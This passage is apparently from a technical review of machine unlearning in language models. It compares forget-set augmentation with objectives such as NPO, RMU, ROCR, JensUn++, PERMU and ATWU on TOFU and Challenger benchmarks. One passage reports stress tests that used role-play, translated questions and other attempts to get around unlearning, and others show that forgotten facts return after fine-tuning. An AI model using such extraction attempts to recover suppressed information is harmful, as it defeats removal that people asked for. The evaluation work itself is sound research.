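BiForget (Xu et al.) compares five methods on TOFU's official forget sets and on augmented versions, changing only the forget set. It measures forget quality, the p-value of TOFU's test against its reference model, where a value near 1 means that the two models' truth ratios are hard to tell apart. When the methods had to forget two authors, augmentation raised forget quality from 0.01 to 0.14 for gradient ascent, from 0.27 to 0.33 for NPO, and from 0.08 to 0.92 for OBLIVIATE, which combines masking with distillation. With 20 authors the gains were smaller, from 0.00 to 0.06 for gradient ascent and from 0.09 to 0.14 for NPO. Scores for retained abilities stayed about the same, except that gradient ascent damaged them slightly less on the larger sets.

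Ji and colleagues got mixed results in tests on 20 TOFU authors. Paraphrases raised their own method's forget quality from 0.0000001 to 0.51, but ordinary methods did worse with the augmented data. NPO's forget quality fell from 0.07 to 0.0001, and its score for retained abilities fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

This is a serious problem for the idea that better data helps regardless of the method, but it doesn't show that paraphrases alone harm NPO. The ordinary methods also received the wrong answers in their retain sets, so their retain term, which trains the model to keep its original predictions, applied to the same questions the model was supposed to forget. The forget and retain terms probably worked against each other. Tripling the forget set also triples the number of updates in each pass through it, which makes it easier to overshoot.

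Outcomes vary more when the forget set is curated. Jha and colleagues gave identical retrieved forget sets to three methods and measured the share of reproducible passages from the requested works that each method suppressed. On average across three models, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, suppressed 10.5%, RMU 32.8%, and UNDIAL, which trains a model towards its own predictions with the target tokens made less likely, 98.2%. A developer who tried only SimNPO might have concluded that the retrieval had failed.

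UNDIAL succeeded, but it also suppressed 83.5% of reproducible passages from works that nobody had asked to remove. The problem remained when Jha and colleagues skipped retrieval and trained SimNPO directly on the passages in the test. It suppressed 99.4% of them across six models, along with 86.3% of the passages it should have kept. They suggest that the works share supporting text in the corpus. The curation methods returned forget sets of different sizes, so comparisons between them reflect both the choice of passages and the amount of training. This doesn't affect the comparison between SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL, which used the same sets.

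ReLearn's results are harder to attribute to data. Xu and colleagues report that, on a test of invented private information with separate validation questions, a model trained with ReLearn forgot 88% of the targets and retained 74% of the other facts. A model trained with a version of NPO forgot 99% and retained 45%. However, NPO used the original questions, while ReLearn used new questions, new answers and a different loss. The forgetting score also counts nonsense as success, including replies that only repeat the word "at". ReLearn's advantage in fluency and retention may come more from the replacement answers than from the variety of questions.

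### The same methods on a narrow and a broad set

The most informative comparison comes from Peleg and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to unlearn the Challenger disaster using two training sets. The narrow set follows the design of an earlier benchmark and contains only direct questions, which name the disaster or the shuttle and ask for a fact. The broad set, SUITE's training data, adds reversed questions and a more varied retain set. Both sets contain ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions of every direct question, so the narrow set is narrow only in the kinds of question it covers.

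| | Narrow set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forget examples | 400 | 375 |
| Reversed forget examples | 0 | 75 |
| Retain examples | 375 | 450 |
| Retain subjects | Closely related topics | Other facts about Challenger, near and distant topics, questions with similar form or words, general knowledge |
| Forget and retain examples matched in pairs | No | Yes |

The test covers 25 facts about the disaster, with direct, reversed and indirect questions in many wordings. Claude wrote the training variants and Gemini wrote the test variants, so the two sets do not share one model's style. The main score is the worst-case forget rate, which is the share of facts the model still reveals in response to at least one test question, so lower is better. Of the methods in the table, PDU treats unlearning as constrained optimization, and JensUn trains the model towards a refusal using a bounded measure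 of the distance between probability distributions. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Worst case, narrow | Worst case, broad | Reversed questions, narrow | Reversed questions, broad | Retain accuracy, narrow | Retain accuracy, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 96 | 12 | 92 | 0 | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 36 | 92 | 24 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| GradDiff | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
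| RMU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

Before unlearning, the model revealed all 25 facts and had a retain accuracy of 51.1%. For the same method, using the broad set makes a very large difference with NPO and PDU. Nearly all of NPO's improvement comes from reversed questions. On direct questions, NPO's rate of revealed facts fell only from 16% to 8%, and PDU's stayed at 12%. GradDiff and JensUn improved by only three facts each, with GradDiff going from four revealed facts to one and JensUn from three to none. Each fact counts for four percentage points.

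Peleg and colleagues tuned the methods separately for each set, which could explain some of these differences. But in their tuning runs, PDU reached 20% on the broad set and 92% on the narrow set with the same learning rate (the size of each update) and loss weights. NPO reached 16% and 96% with almost the same settings, so tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement in forgetting. At those settings, however, NPO's retain accuracy was 33.1% on the broad set, well below its 40.8% on the narrow set, and PDU's replies to general requests became much worse.

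The evidence for GradDiff is weaker. On the broad set, changing only its retain-loss weight moved the worst-case rate between 0% and 68%, a far larger range than the drop from 16% to 4%. Its selected learning rate was also ten times lower on the broad set, which may explain much of the recovery in retain accuracy.

Methods trained on the same data still differ widely. The narrow set contains no reversed questions, yet after training on it, the JensUn model revealed only 12% of facts when asked reversed questions, compared with 92% for NPO. GradDiff's 8% is less impressive because the model lost more than half its retain accuracy and could no longer answer many questions at all, while JensUn lost only about five points. Forgetting can therefore extend beyond a narrow forget set. RMU still revealed every fact after training on the broad set, even though that set includes reversed questions.

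RMU may have failed because it taught the model to react to the capitalized name "Challenger". After training on the narrow set, the model produced gibberish for all ten harmless test questions containing that word, such as one about the Dodge car, but gave readable answers when the word began with a lowercase letter. Reversed and indirect questions leave the name out, so they would not trigger the reaction.

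### Separating the ingredients

The broad set changes several things at once, and Peleg and colleagues isolated only some of them. Their clearest result concerns the pairing of each forget example with a retain example in the same format during training. For instance, they could pair the question about Challenger's 73 seconds with the one about Usain Bolt's 100 metres. They then repeated the broad training without this pairing.

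| Method | Worst case, paired | Worst case, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 12% | 28% |
| PDU | 36% | 72% |
| GradDiff | 4% | 40% |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% |

Without pairing, JensUn did no better than on the narrow set, and GradDiff did worse. NPO still did much better than its 96% on the narrow set, so most of its improvement must come from something other than pairing in the broad data. Pairing had no consistent effect on retain accuracy, although retain examples are usually included to protect retained knowledge.

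The toy example from the previous section suggests why matched retain questions could improve forgetting. The score for the Challenger answer is $f + w$, where $f$ is the fact term and $w$ is the wording term. Suppose the score for a retain answer in the same wording is $g + w$. A forget update lowers $f$ and $w$ equally, and an equal retain update raises $g$ and $w$. The changes to $w$ cancel, so the Challenger score falls only because $f$ falls. The score then falls as much under an unseen wording as under the trained one. Without the retain question, it would fall only half as much under the unseen wording as under the trained one.

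Real updates will rarely cancel this exactly, because the retain loss may have little effect until some damage has occurred. The example also doesn't explain why the matching examples need to occur together, since the order of updates doesn't matter in it. But it does show that better retain data can have the same effect as adding more wordings to the forget set.

The reversed questions probably cut NPO's reversed-question rate from 92% to 0%, since the rate still fell to 12% without pairing. But Peleg and colleagues did not add reversed questions to the narrow set while keeping its retain examples the same, so the separate effect of the reversed questions is unknown. They also left out groups of retain questions one at a time, including those that resemble forget questions in form and those that share their words. Forgetting did not change, but they tested this only with JensUn++, their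 refinement of JensUn. JensUn++ had already reached 4% on the narrow set and 0% on the broad one, which left little room for any ingredient to show an effect.

The comparison provides even less evidence about the number of paraphrases or the value of fill-in-the-blank items, because both sets have them. The evidence for extra wordings comes from BiForget, from Ji and colleagues' assistant model, and from varying the syntax of TOFU's name questions. None of those experiments adds reversed questions, so no single study compares the value of a new wording with that of a new type of question.

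### Questions that neither set contains

A broad forget set could lower the test scores simply by covering more of the test. Indirect questions, which identify the disaster without naming it, help check for this because they appear in neither training set.

After training on the narrow set, indirect questions revealed three facts that direct questions did not for each of NPO, PDU and GradDiff. After training on the broad set, they revealed one such fact for NPO, two for PDU and none for GradDiff. The number fell from 19 to 15 for RMU and was zero in both cases for JensUn. These differences all suggest some generalization beyond the forms used in training, but most are only one to three facts.

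Indirect questions are also an easier test than they look, because they keep the same answer, "73 seconds", which the direct examples have already made improbable. Reversed questions have a different answer, and NPO and PDU failed on them after training on the narrow set. For NPO, 400 examples of direct questions hardly helped with reversed ones.

The good results on reversed questions should be read cautiously for a related reason. All 25 questions ask for the event or the shuttle involved, so training can suppress most of their answers by making "Challenger" improbable, without removing 25 separate links. Researchers could test for this with questions that have the answer "Challenger" but are unrelated to the disaster, such as which shuttle carried Sally Ride into space in 1983. If the model could still answer those but not the reversed forget questions, that would be much stronger evidence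 that training had removed the links.

Peleg and colleagues tested other unseen forms of question after training models on the broad data for four topics in succession. Questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other attempts to get around the unlearning raised the worst-case rate by no more than two points. But that increase counts only facts that no ordinary question had revealed, and they did not compare these models with ones trained on narrow data. Xu and colleagues report that a role-play prompt also failed to weaken ReLearn's forgetting, and that their forgetting score rose by 6.9%. A refusal triggered by the prompt would count as forgetting, so part of that rise may have little to do with the varied questions.

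Broad data worked less well across the four topics than the Challenger results suggest. In the Llama model, the average worst-case rate was 38% for GradDiff, 29% for NPO and 14% for JensUn. This may be partly because Peleg and colleagues chose the settings on Challenger alone, and unlearning one topic after another may also have interfered with earlier forgetting. They compared narrow and broad training only for Challenger, so it is uncertain how much broad data helps on other topics.

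Low scores after broad training don't show that the information is gone, either. When Peleg and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on the retain questions alone, forgotten facts came back. For a small Ministral model, the worst-case rate rose from 10% or less to 23% with JensUn++, and reached 45% with JensUn. The retain questions are meant to exclude the target facts, so the models had probably kept some of the information.

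### Cost, errors and diminishing returns

Generating extra examples takes little money or time. ReLearn's synthetic data cost about $0.42 per dataset, and generation and training together took about four hours for the private information dataset. BiForget generated a forget set for the whole Harry Potter domain in about five hours on one H100. Finding good training settings can take much longer. Peleg and colleagues trained on one topic in about an hour and a half, but spent 96 hours searching for settings for the Llama model.

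Errors in the examples are a bigger concern, because the model trains on them as if they were correct. One of ReLearn's published examples concerns the email address of an invented person, Isabella Marquez. Its context variant asks for her professional address at "XYZ Corporation", an employer the original pair doesn't mention, so the question has changed. Another replacement answer leaves out the address but reveals that it follows a standard format associated with her name, which would help someone guess it. Older forget sets have mistakes too. Peleg and colleagues found that one of the 20 Challenger questions in the earlier benchmark asked which NASA centre ran the shuttle programme, a fact they think a model should keep.

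A model's own rephrasings may also be poor when it knows little about the subject. In Xu and colleagues' tests on hazardous knowledge, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 71% of biosecurity questions and 47% of cybersecurity questions correctly before unlearning. With RMU, BiForget's texts reduced biosecurity accuracy to 26.5%, slightly lower than the 28.4% with the official forget set. For cybersecurity, the official set reduced accuracy more, to 26.3% compared with 28.6% for BiForget's texts. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's weaker knowledge of cybersecurity.

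They also measured diminishing returns in the variety of the examples. Rephrasing increased TOFU's diversity score by 26% for two authors but by only 7% for 20, and BiForget's measure of variety levelled off within about one round. However, that measure compares meanings, which a faithful paraphrase preserves, so it could level off while new wordings were still helping the model to forget. Peleg and colleagues' narrow set provides more direct evidence that paraphrases alone may not be enough. A model trained with NPO on 16 versions of every direct question still revealed four of the 25 facts when asked direct questions in new words.

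## The view that the unlearning objective decides

Models trained on the same examples with different objectives can forget very differently. After training on the narrow Challenger set, for example, the NPO model still answered most reversed questions, while the JensUn model answered few. Researchers who emphasize the objective think that gradient ascent and NPO are wrong to target the probability of particular sentences. Some would instead change how the model represents a subject. Others train the model to give a specific reply in place of the answer, or penalize only the words that convey the fact.

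### Redirecting a name

*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* introduces Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR). The method rests on the idea that questions about Stephen King, for example, can take endless forms but all involve the same concept. ROCR edits one matrix in the model so that King's name retrieves the information the model stores about someone else, such as Donald Trump.

The matrix belongs to a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component of every layer. The MLP first turns the hidden state into a vector of activations $k$. The matrix $W$ then turns $k$ into an output $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Earlier interpretability research suggests that the model gathers information about a person at the last token of their name, where MLPs then add facts about that person.

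To find the activation for King, the researchers run five sentences containing the name through the model and average the activations at its last token. Call this average $k_f$, the MLP's output for it $v_f$, and the hidden state there $h_f$. Sentences about Trump give an average hidden state $h_t$ in the same way. The edited MLP should then produce

$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f),$$

which moves the hidden state from King to Trump.

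The edit should leave other subjects alone, so the researchers use 100,000 Wikipedia entries to estimate which activations the model needs elsewhere. Let $P$ project onto the directions those activations don't use, known as their null space. The update minimizes

$$\lVert (W+\tilde\Delta P)k_f - v_r\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\Delta P\rVert^2,$$

and has the closed form

$$\Delta = R\,k_f^{\top}P\,(k_f k_f^{\top}P + I)^{-1}, \qquad R = v_r - v_f.$$

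Because $P$ is a projection, this simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{R\,(Pk_f)^{\top}}{1+\lVert Pk_f\rVert^2}.$$

The update is one column times one row, so it has rank one. For any text with activation $k$, the MLP's output changes by $R$ times $k_f^{\top}Pk/(1+\lVert Pk_f\rVert^2)$. Activations that lie entirely in the protected directions produce no change. The output for King's name moves a fraction $\lVert Pk_f\rVert^2/(1+\lVert Pk_f\rVert^2)$ of the way to the target. The edit therefore reaches a question only if the question activates the concept at that layer, and the question's form matters only through that activation. An edit requires no gradient training and takes about 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

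The table shows how much the probability of the right answer fell in Llama 3 8B, relative to the original model. The baseline in each row is whichever of gradient ascent, NPO, refusal training and DPO caused the most forgetting.

| Format | Forgotten facts, ROCR | Forgotten facts, best baseline | Retained facts, ROCR | Retained facts, same baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71.5% | 58.1% (refusal training) | 3.5% | 48.1% |
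| Fill-in-the-blank | 59.6% | 53.4% (NPO) | 7.8% | 21.3% |
| Multiple choice | 24.5% | 20.0% (gradient ascent) | 3.1% | 8.4% |
| Answer spelled out by character | 28.7% | 19.2% (refusal training) | 1.8% | 13.9% |

ROCR's clearest advantage is in what the model retains. Its lead is small on multiple-choice questions, where the right option still had an average probability of 54%, down from 71% but well above the 25% expected from guessing. If the edit had replaced the concept, switching to multiple choice should have mattered much less. The redirection may be incomplete, or the listed options may give the model enough clues to recover the answer.

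On Mistral 7B, NPO produced a larger drop than ROCR on fill-in-the-blank questions (55.2% against 44.9%) and on spelled-out answers (79.5% against 22.2%). But NPO also reduced the probability of retained answers in those formats by 31.6% and 71.6%, which means that much of its apparent forgetting was general damage.

The researchers also varied the destination of the edit while keeping its location fixed. Redirecting King to random noise worked slightly less well than redirecting him to another person, and famous people worked better than obscure ones. A vector chosen to trigger refusals did best on direct questions, but its results varied more between formats. When the researchers varied the layer they edited, forgetting was strongest at a fairly early layer. It was weaker at the earliest layer, where the model may not yet have assembled the name into a concept.

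ROCR has three limitations that these scores hardly reflect. First, the edit triggers only when a question contains the subject's name, so "Who wrote *The Shining*?" doesn't trigger it. Second, the edit applies to everything about the subject, so redirecting the shuttle Challenger would affect its first flight as well as the disaster. Third, the edited model gives a false answer instead of "I don't know". When the researchers asked for King's first published novel, it answered *The Art of the Deal*. A person who asks a company to delete their data may not want the model to attribute someone else's biography to them.

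### Matching a target distribution

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, also object to replacing facts with invented ones. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed phrase, "No idea". It measures the distance between the model's predictions $Q$ and the desired predictions $P$ with the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q),$$

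where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the more common measure. JSD has an upper limit, so no single token can produce an arbitrarily large loss.

For a forget question $x$, let $z_1,\dots,z_T$ be the phrase "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the original answer. Let $\delta_{z_t}$ be the distribution that gives all its probability to $z_t$. The forget loss sums

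$$\text{JSD}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,z_{<t})\,\Vert\,\delta_{z_t}\big)$$

over the positions $t$. On retain examples, the loss uses the same divergence between the current and original models' predictions. JensUn therefore doesn't teach the retain answers, which GradDiff does and which can make a model better at exactly the questions in the retain set.

Ordinary refusal training minimizes the negative log-probability of the refusal, which is equivalent to using KL with this kind of target. Singh and colleagues compared how hard the two losses push at the start of training. If the model gives the desired refusal token probability $q$, the gradients with respect to its logits have total absolute size

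$$G_{\text{KL}} = 2(1-q), \qquad G_{\text{JSD}} = q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q = 0.001$, the gradient is about 2.0 for KL and 0.007 for JSD. The JSD gradient grows to about 0.31 when $q$ is near a third, then shrinks as the refusal becomes certain. The retain loss has no gradient at first because the model hasn't changed yet. The KL forget loss can therefore do a lot of damage before the retain loss starts to counteract it, whereas with JSD both gradients start small.

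Singh and colleagues tested the methods on 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Challenger disaster. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a worst-case forget rate of 76%. JensUn lowered it to 0%, KL to 1%, GradDiff to 2%, NPO to 6%, RMU to 12% and DPO to 32%. JensUn and KL scored almost the same, which suggests that JensUn's gentler start did little to extend forgetting to new wordings. It did limit the damage to the model's other abilities. Retain accuracy fell from 60.1% to 56.0% with JensUn and to 51.3% with KL. On general requests, JensUn's win rate against the original model was 48% and KL's was 36%, where 50% means equal quality.

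The two methods also differed after Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain set. KL's worst-case rate rose to 51% and JensUn's to 23%. Doubling the unlearning steps to 400 lowered JensUn's rate to 3% but left KL's at 51%. A loss that does little damage lets developers train for longer, which can make forgetting harder to reverse even when results on the original test don't improve.

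### Mixed prefixes and balanced gradients

On forget questions, a model trained with JensUn often produces "NoNoNo" and similar strings instead of the intended phrase, "No idea". This is possibly because the target is only as long as the original answer, so when that answer is very short, training may specify only the first word of the phrase.

JensUn++, from Peleg and colleagues, uses a complete refusal in the model's own style, such as "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." It also trains the model to refuse after it has begun to give the answer. Let $y$ be the old answer and $r$ the refusal. Training builds the mixed sequence

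$$\tilde y(i) = (y_1,\dots,y_i,r_1,\dots,r_m).$$

Half the time the prefix length $i$ is 0, so the refusal starts at once. Otherwise the method picks $i$ with probability proportional to $1/i$, which favours short prefixes. If the old answer is "73 seconds", the method may give the model the question followed by "73" and train it to continue with "Unfortunately". At every position within the prefix, the loss also favours the first word of the refusal over the next word of the answer. This training targets the weakness Yoon and colleagues found when they supplied the opening of an old answer and the model completed it with the right name.

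The other main change is to rescale the forget loss during training. If $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the forget and retain losses with respect to the logits, the method minimizes

$$\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert}{\lVert g_f\rVert+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. With the weights that Peleg and colleagues chose for Llama, $\lambda_f = 0.33$ and $\lambda_r=1$, the forget loss pushes on the logits about a third as hard as the retain loss. The scaling applies only while both losses are above a small threshold. JensUn++ also pairs forget and retain questions of the same format, as the other methods do on the broad set.

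Peleg and colleagues removed these features one at a time, using the broad Challenger data throughout.

| Version of JensUn++ | Worst-case forget rate | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0% | 50.5% |
| No mixed prefixes | 48% | 50.6% |
| No loss on the prefix tokens | 0% | 48.8% |
| No gradient balancing, higher learning rate | 0% | 49.8% |
| No pairing | 0% | 48.0% |
| Refusal without "Unfortunately" | 8% | 49.2% |

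Removing the mixed prefixes brought back 12 of the 25 facts, although the examples were the same and retain accuracy hardly changed. The training loss still fell below one millionth. This is the cleanest evidence that the objective affects how far forgetting reaches, because neither different data nor broader damage can explain the change. However, it comes from one model and one topic.

JensUn has no mixed prefixes, yet it also reached 0% on this data. Its garbled output may be part of the reason. A model that can no longer reply coherently to questions about the disaster can't easily produce the old answer, whereas one that has learned only to refuse familiar questions can still produce it when the wording changes.

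Gradient balancing was more useful than it appears from the table. Without it, the model didn't forget even the basic facts at the usual learning rate, and Peleg and colleagues had to raise the learning rate more than tenfold. After fine-tuning on the retain questions, the worst-case rate for the version without balancing rose to 44%, compared with 16% for the complete method.

The larger test was to remove four topics in sequence: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. The last column below covers other facts about the same subjects, such as the year of Challenger's first flight.

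| Method | Worst-case forget rate | Gibberish on forget questions | Retain accuracy | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 95% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 44.0% |
| GradDiff | 38% | 84.1% | 47.4% | 17.3% |
| PDU | 33% | 79.6% | 51.8% | 30.7% |
| NPO | 29% | 25.3% | 43.3% | 24.0% |
| JensUn | 14% | 77.2% | 50.0% | 25.3% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 0.0% | 51.6% | 38.7% |

The 3% is three facts out of 100, all from the Spears topic, which the model unlearned last. On a small Ministral model, the gap in forgetting nearly disappeared, with worst-case rates of 3% for JensUn++, 4% for JensUn and 6% for GradDiff. But JensUn still gave gibberish 73.2% of the time and GradDiff 94.1%, while JensUn++ gave none. The evidence for JensUn++ is therefore stronger on the quality of its replies than on how far its forgetting reaches.

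### Hiding the subject from the model

PERMU, the perturbation method from Wang and colleagues, gets its target from the model itself. It runs the model on a forget question $x$, then on a version $x'$ in which random noise disturbs the vectors for the subject's name. The noise makes the model behave as if it couldn't recognize the subject. Wang and colleagues chose to disturb the subject's name because, on their measure, the model's output was about 1.9 to 2.6 times as sensitive to changes in those words as to changes in others.

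PERMU then trains the model towards

$$p_{\text{target}}(y) = p(y|x') - C\,p(y|x),$$

where $C$ controls the strength of forgetting. Suppose the model normally gives "73" a probability of 0.90 and "about" 0.05, and gives them 0.10 and 0.30 when noise hides Challenger's name. With $C=0.5$, the new values are $-0.35$ and 0.275. Words that suit the grammar stay likely and the fact does not. Taken literally, a target with a negative value isn't a probability distribution, and a cross-entropy loss that uses it performs gradient ascent on "73". Subtracting logits and converting the result to probabilities would avoid this.

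In principle, the target covers rewordings of the answer as well as its exact text, because the subtraction lowers the probability of every continuation that depends on recognizing the subject. Wang and colleagues tested this on TOFU with rephrased questions. The figures below are average probabilities of the correct answer after Llama-2-7B unlearned ten authors.

| Method | Original questions | Rephrased questions |
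|---|---|---|
| Model that never saw the ten authors | 14.6% | 12.3% |
| PERMU | 39.2% | 30.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| NPO | 84.4% | 61.5% |

PERMU does much better than the baselines on the rephrased questions, but also on the originals. The baseline models had barely forgotten the text they trained on, so their results provide little evidence about whether forgetting would have generalized. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to give all methods similar overall utility, which limited how much the baselines forgot.

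That measure of utility also favors PERMU. PERMU gave the correct answer an average probability of 88.2% on the authors it should have retained, compared with 97.6% for gradient ascent. It still had the highest overall utility because its scores on real authors and world facts were well above those of the model that had never seen the forgotten authors. PERMU's advantage might have been smaller if the methods had been compared at equal performance on the retained authors.

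PERMU's advantage also shrank when there were more authors to forget. With two authors, it lowered the answer probability on rephrased questions to 14.8%, about the level of a model that never saw those authors. With 20 authors, the probability was 38.0%, only slightly better than the 41.2% from Ji and colleagues' assistant-model method. A model that never saw those 20 authors was at 12.1%.

### Penalizing the words that carry the fact

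Another way to stop a model from unlearning mere phrasing is to leave the phrasing out of the forget loss. In "Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff", the loss should fall mainly on "73". *Learning What to Forget* defines the distinction through the damage that forgetting a token would do. If $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss, $R^*$ its minimum, and $\ell_i$ the forget loss on token $i$ with minimum $\ell_{\min}$, the token's retain conflict is

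$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta\big[R(\theta)-R^*+\ell_i(\theta)-\ell_{\min}\big].$$

A low conflict value means some model could forget the token and still do well on the retain set. "73" should have a low value, while "after" should have a higher one because the model has to predict it in similar sentences elsewhere.

Calculating this for every token would require a separate optimization each time. The method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), instead uses the logistic function $\sigma$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, to learn a score from each token's hidden state $h_i$,

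$$g_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i),$$

and alternates between updating the scorer and the language model. A further term controls the average score, since otherwise the scorer could reduce conflict by selecting nothing. Against labels for which tokens carry the facts in TOFU, the scorer ranked a labelled token above an unlabelled one about 75% of the time. The best earlier rules managed about 68%.

For a selected token, the method uses a saturated form of gradient ascent,

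$$p^{\beta}\log p,$$

where $p$ is the token's probability. The factor $p^\beta$ is meant to reduce the push once the token becomes unlikely. If training differentiates the whole expression, its minimum is at $p=e^{-1/\beta}$, or 0.87 for the $\beta=7$ selected on TOFU, which would leave the facts easy to retrieve. The method's low forget scores suggest that training treats $p^\beta$ as a fixed weight. The full method also puts the score $g_i$ in the exponent, which softens the updates for tokens it is unsure about.

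An experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 20 authors tests the choice of tokens separately from the shape of the loss. The table gives the relative reduction in the worst-case forget score, with the relative loss of retained answers in brackets.

| Tokens in the forget loss | Gradient ascent | Saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 37.8% (13.0%) | 50.0% (8.5%) |
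| Only tokens labelled as carrying the fact | 47.4% (7.9%) | 90.2% (3.9%) |

Perfect labels add about 10 points with plain gradient ascent and 40 with the saturated loss. This complicates the claim that unlearning fails because it targets the phrasing, since plain gradient ascent leaves many facts available under a paraphrase even when the loss covers only the right words. ATWU's learned scores gave an 84.4% reduction without the labels, with a loss of 6.3% of retained answers.

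### Comparing objectives with retained knowledge in view

*Learning What to Forget* also compares ATWU with other objectives on TOFU. For each forget question, a judge scores the answers to several paraphrases, with and without examples from the retain set in the prompt, and only the most revealing answer counts. Questions about retained material get the average score instead. The table shows results for a small model that unlearned 10 authors and a larger one that unlearned 20.

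| Objective | Worst-case score, 1B model | Retained, 1B | Worst-case score, 8B model | Retained, 8B | Win rate, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.5 | 42.9 | 99.5 | 67.8 | 50.0 |
| GradDiff | 68.6 | 36.1 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| DPO | 50.5 | 38.6 | 40.2 | 57.6 | 38.5 |
| NPO | 47.5 | 38.4 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 48.5 |
| Saturated loss, all tokens | 53.0 | 40.2 | 33.0 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
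| RMU | not tested | not tested | 12.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 61.3 | 11.0 |
| ATWU | 37.5 | 37.1 | 4.8 | 65.4 | 58.0 |

JensUn achieved perfect forgetting in the small model, but the result isn't useful because the model also lost nearly every answer it should have kept. The larger model kept most of those answers after JensUn, but its win rate on general requests fell to 11%. ATWU made the larger model forget almost as much and did far less harm.

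The methods ranked differently when the 8B model had only two authors to forget. JensUn's worst-case score was 95.0, so it forgot almost nothing. DPO had the best score at 12.5, and ATWU scored 45.0. The researchers chose most settings on the 20-author task with the small model, then adjusted the learning rate for the larger one. A smaller forget set means fewer updates, so with settings that suit 20 authors, training may stop too early for two. ATWU also has less text to learn its token scores from.

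On ten real people from RWKU, unlearning reduced the worst-case score by between 12.3% (with DPO) and 85.4% (with JensUn). GradDiff and ATWU reduced it by similar amounts, 81.9% and 81.4%, but GradDiff lost 36.7% of retained performance and ATWU lost 22.7%. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences are not reliable.

### Tuning, damage and refusal

Tuning can change a method's ranking considerably, as it did for RMU. Earlier work had placed RMU below several preference-based methods on TOFU. After a wider search, which included the layer to modify, it ranked third in the 8B comparison on the difference between forgetting and damage, close behind ATWU and JensUn. Small changes to the learning rate can matter as much as a new objective. In the Challenger sweeps by Peleg and colleagues, doubling the learning rate from one to two millionths cut JensUn++'s worst-case rate from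 96% to 4%, and doubling it from two to four millionths cut JensUn's from 96% to 0%.

The result also depends on the test. On the broad Challenger set, the model revealed only 8% of the facts after RMU when asked directly, which fits RMU's good result on TOFU's paraphrases. But RMU failed on the reversed questions, which leave out the subject's name.

The same sweeps allow a fairer comparison of objectives at similar levels of damage. The table lists the lowest worst-case rate each method reached with retain accuracy between 39% and 43%. Retain accuracy was 51.1% before unlearning. All runs used the broad Challenger data.

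| Objective | Worst-case forget rate | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 41.4% |
| NPO | 12% | 39.8% |
| PDU | 16% | 40.6% |
| Saturated loss, all tokens | 44% | 42.5% |
| SimNPO | 60% | 41.4% |

Broader damage can't explain a range this wide. With UNDIAL at its highest learning rate, the model kept only 1.2% retain accuracy but still revealed 68% of the target facts. The objective affects how far forgetting reaches, but no ranking holds everywhere, since GradDiff leads this table and came last on TOFU. Methods that ease off once the trained answer becomes improbable may stop before the fact is hard to retrieve in other ways, although Peleg and colleagues tried only a few settings for each method.

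For objectives that train a refusal, a low worst-case rate can also mean that the model has learned to refuse all questions about the subject. Singh and colleagues checked for this and found refusals or degenerate text in only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retain questions. In an earlier version of that benchmark, though, the retain questions for Challenger were about other missions, such as Apollo 11 and Columbia, not about the shuttle itself.

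After training on the narrow set, neither JensUn nor JensUn++ correctly answered any of Peleg and colleagues' questions about the shuttle itself, although the original model had answered 44% correctly. JensUn++ refused to give the year of Challenger's first flight. JensUn's accuracy on closely related topics stayed at 36%, so its forgetting covered the whole subject but extended little beyond it. After training on the broad set, which includes other facts about the shuttle among its retain examples, JensUn++ still revealed none of the target facts and correctly answered 36% of the questions about the shuttle.

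## The view that how a fact was learned decides

Changing the forget set or the objective affects only the last stage of training. By then the model has already stored the fact, and how it did so may limit how widely later training can remove it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the order of the lessons changed which answers gradient ascent suppressed, which suggested that a model's history matters. Fuller evidence comes from research on how models learn facts, which found that they often learn a fact in one form and can't use it in another.

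### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people so that they would know every text the model was trained on. They gave each of 100,000 people a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote one six-sentence biography per person. Each sentence used one of about 50 templates, but the sentences always followed the same order and only the first gave the person's name. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

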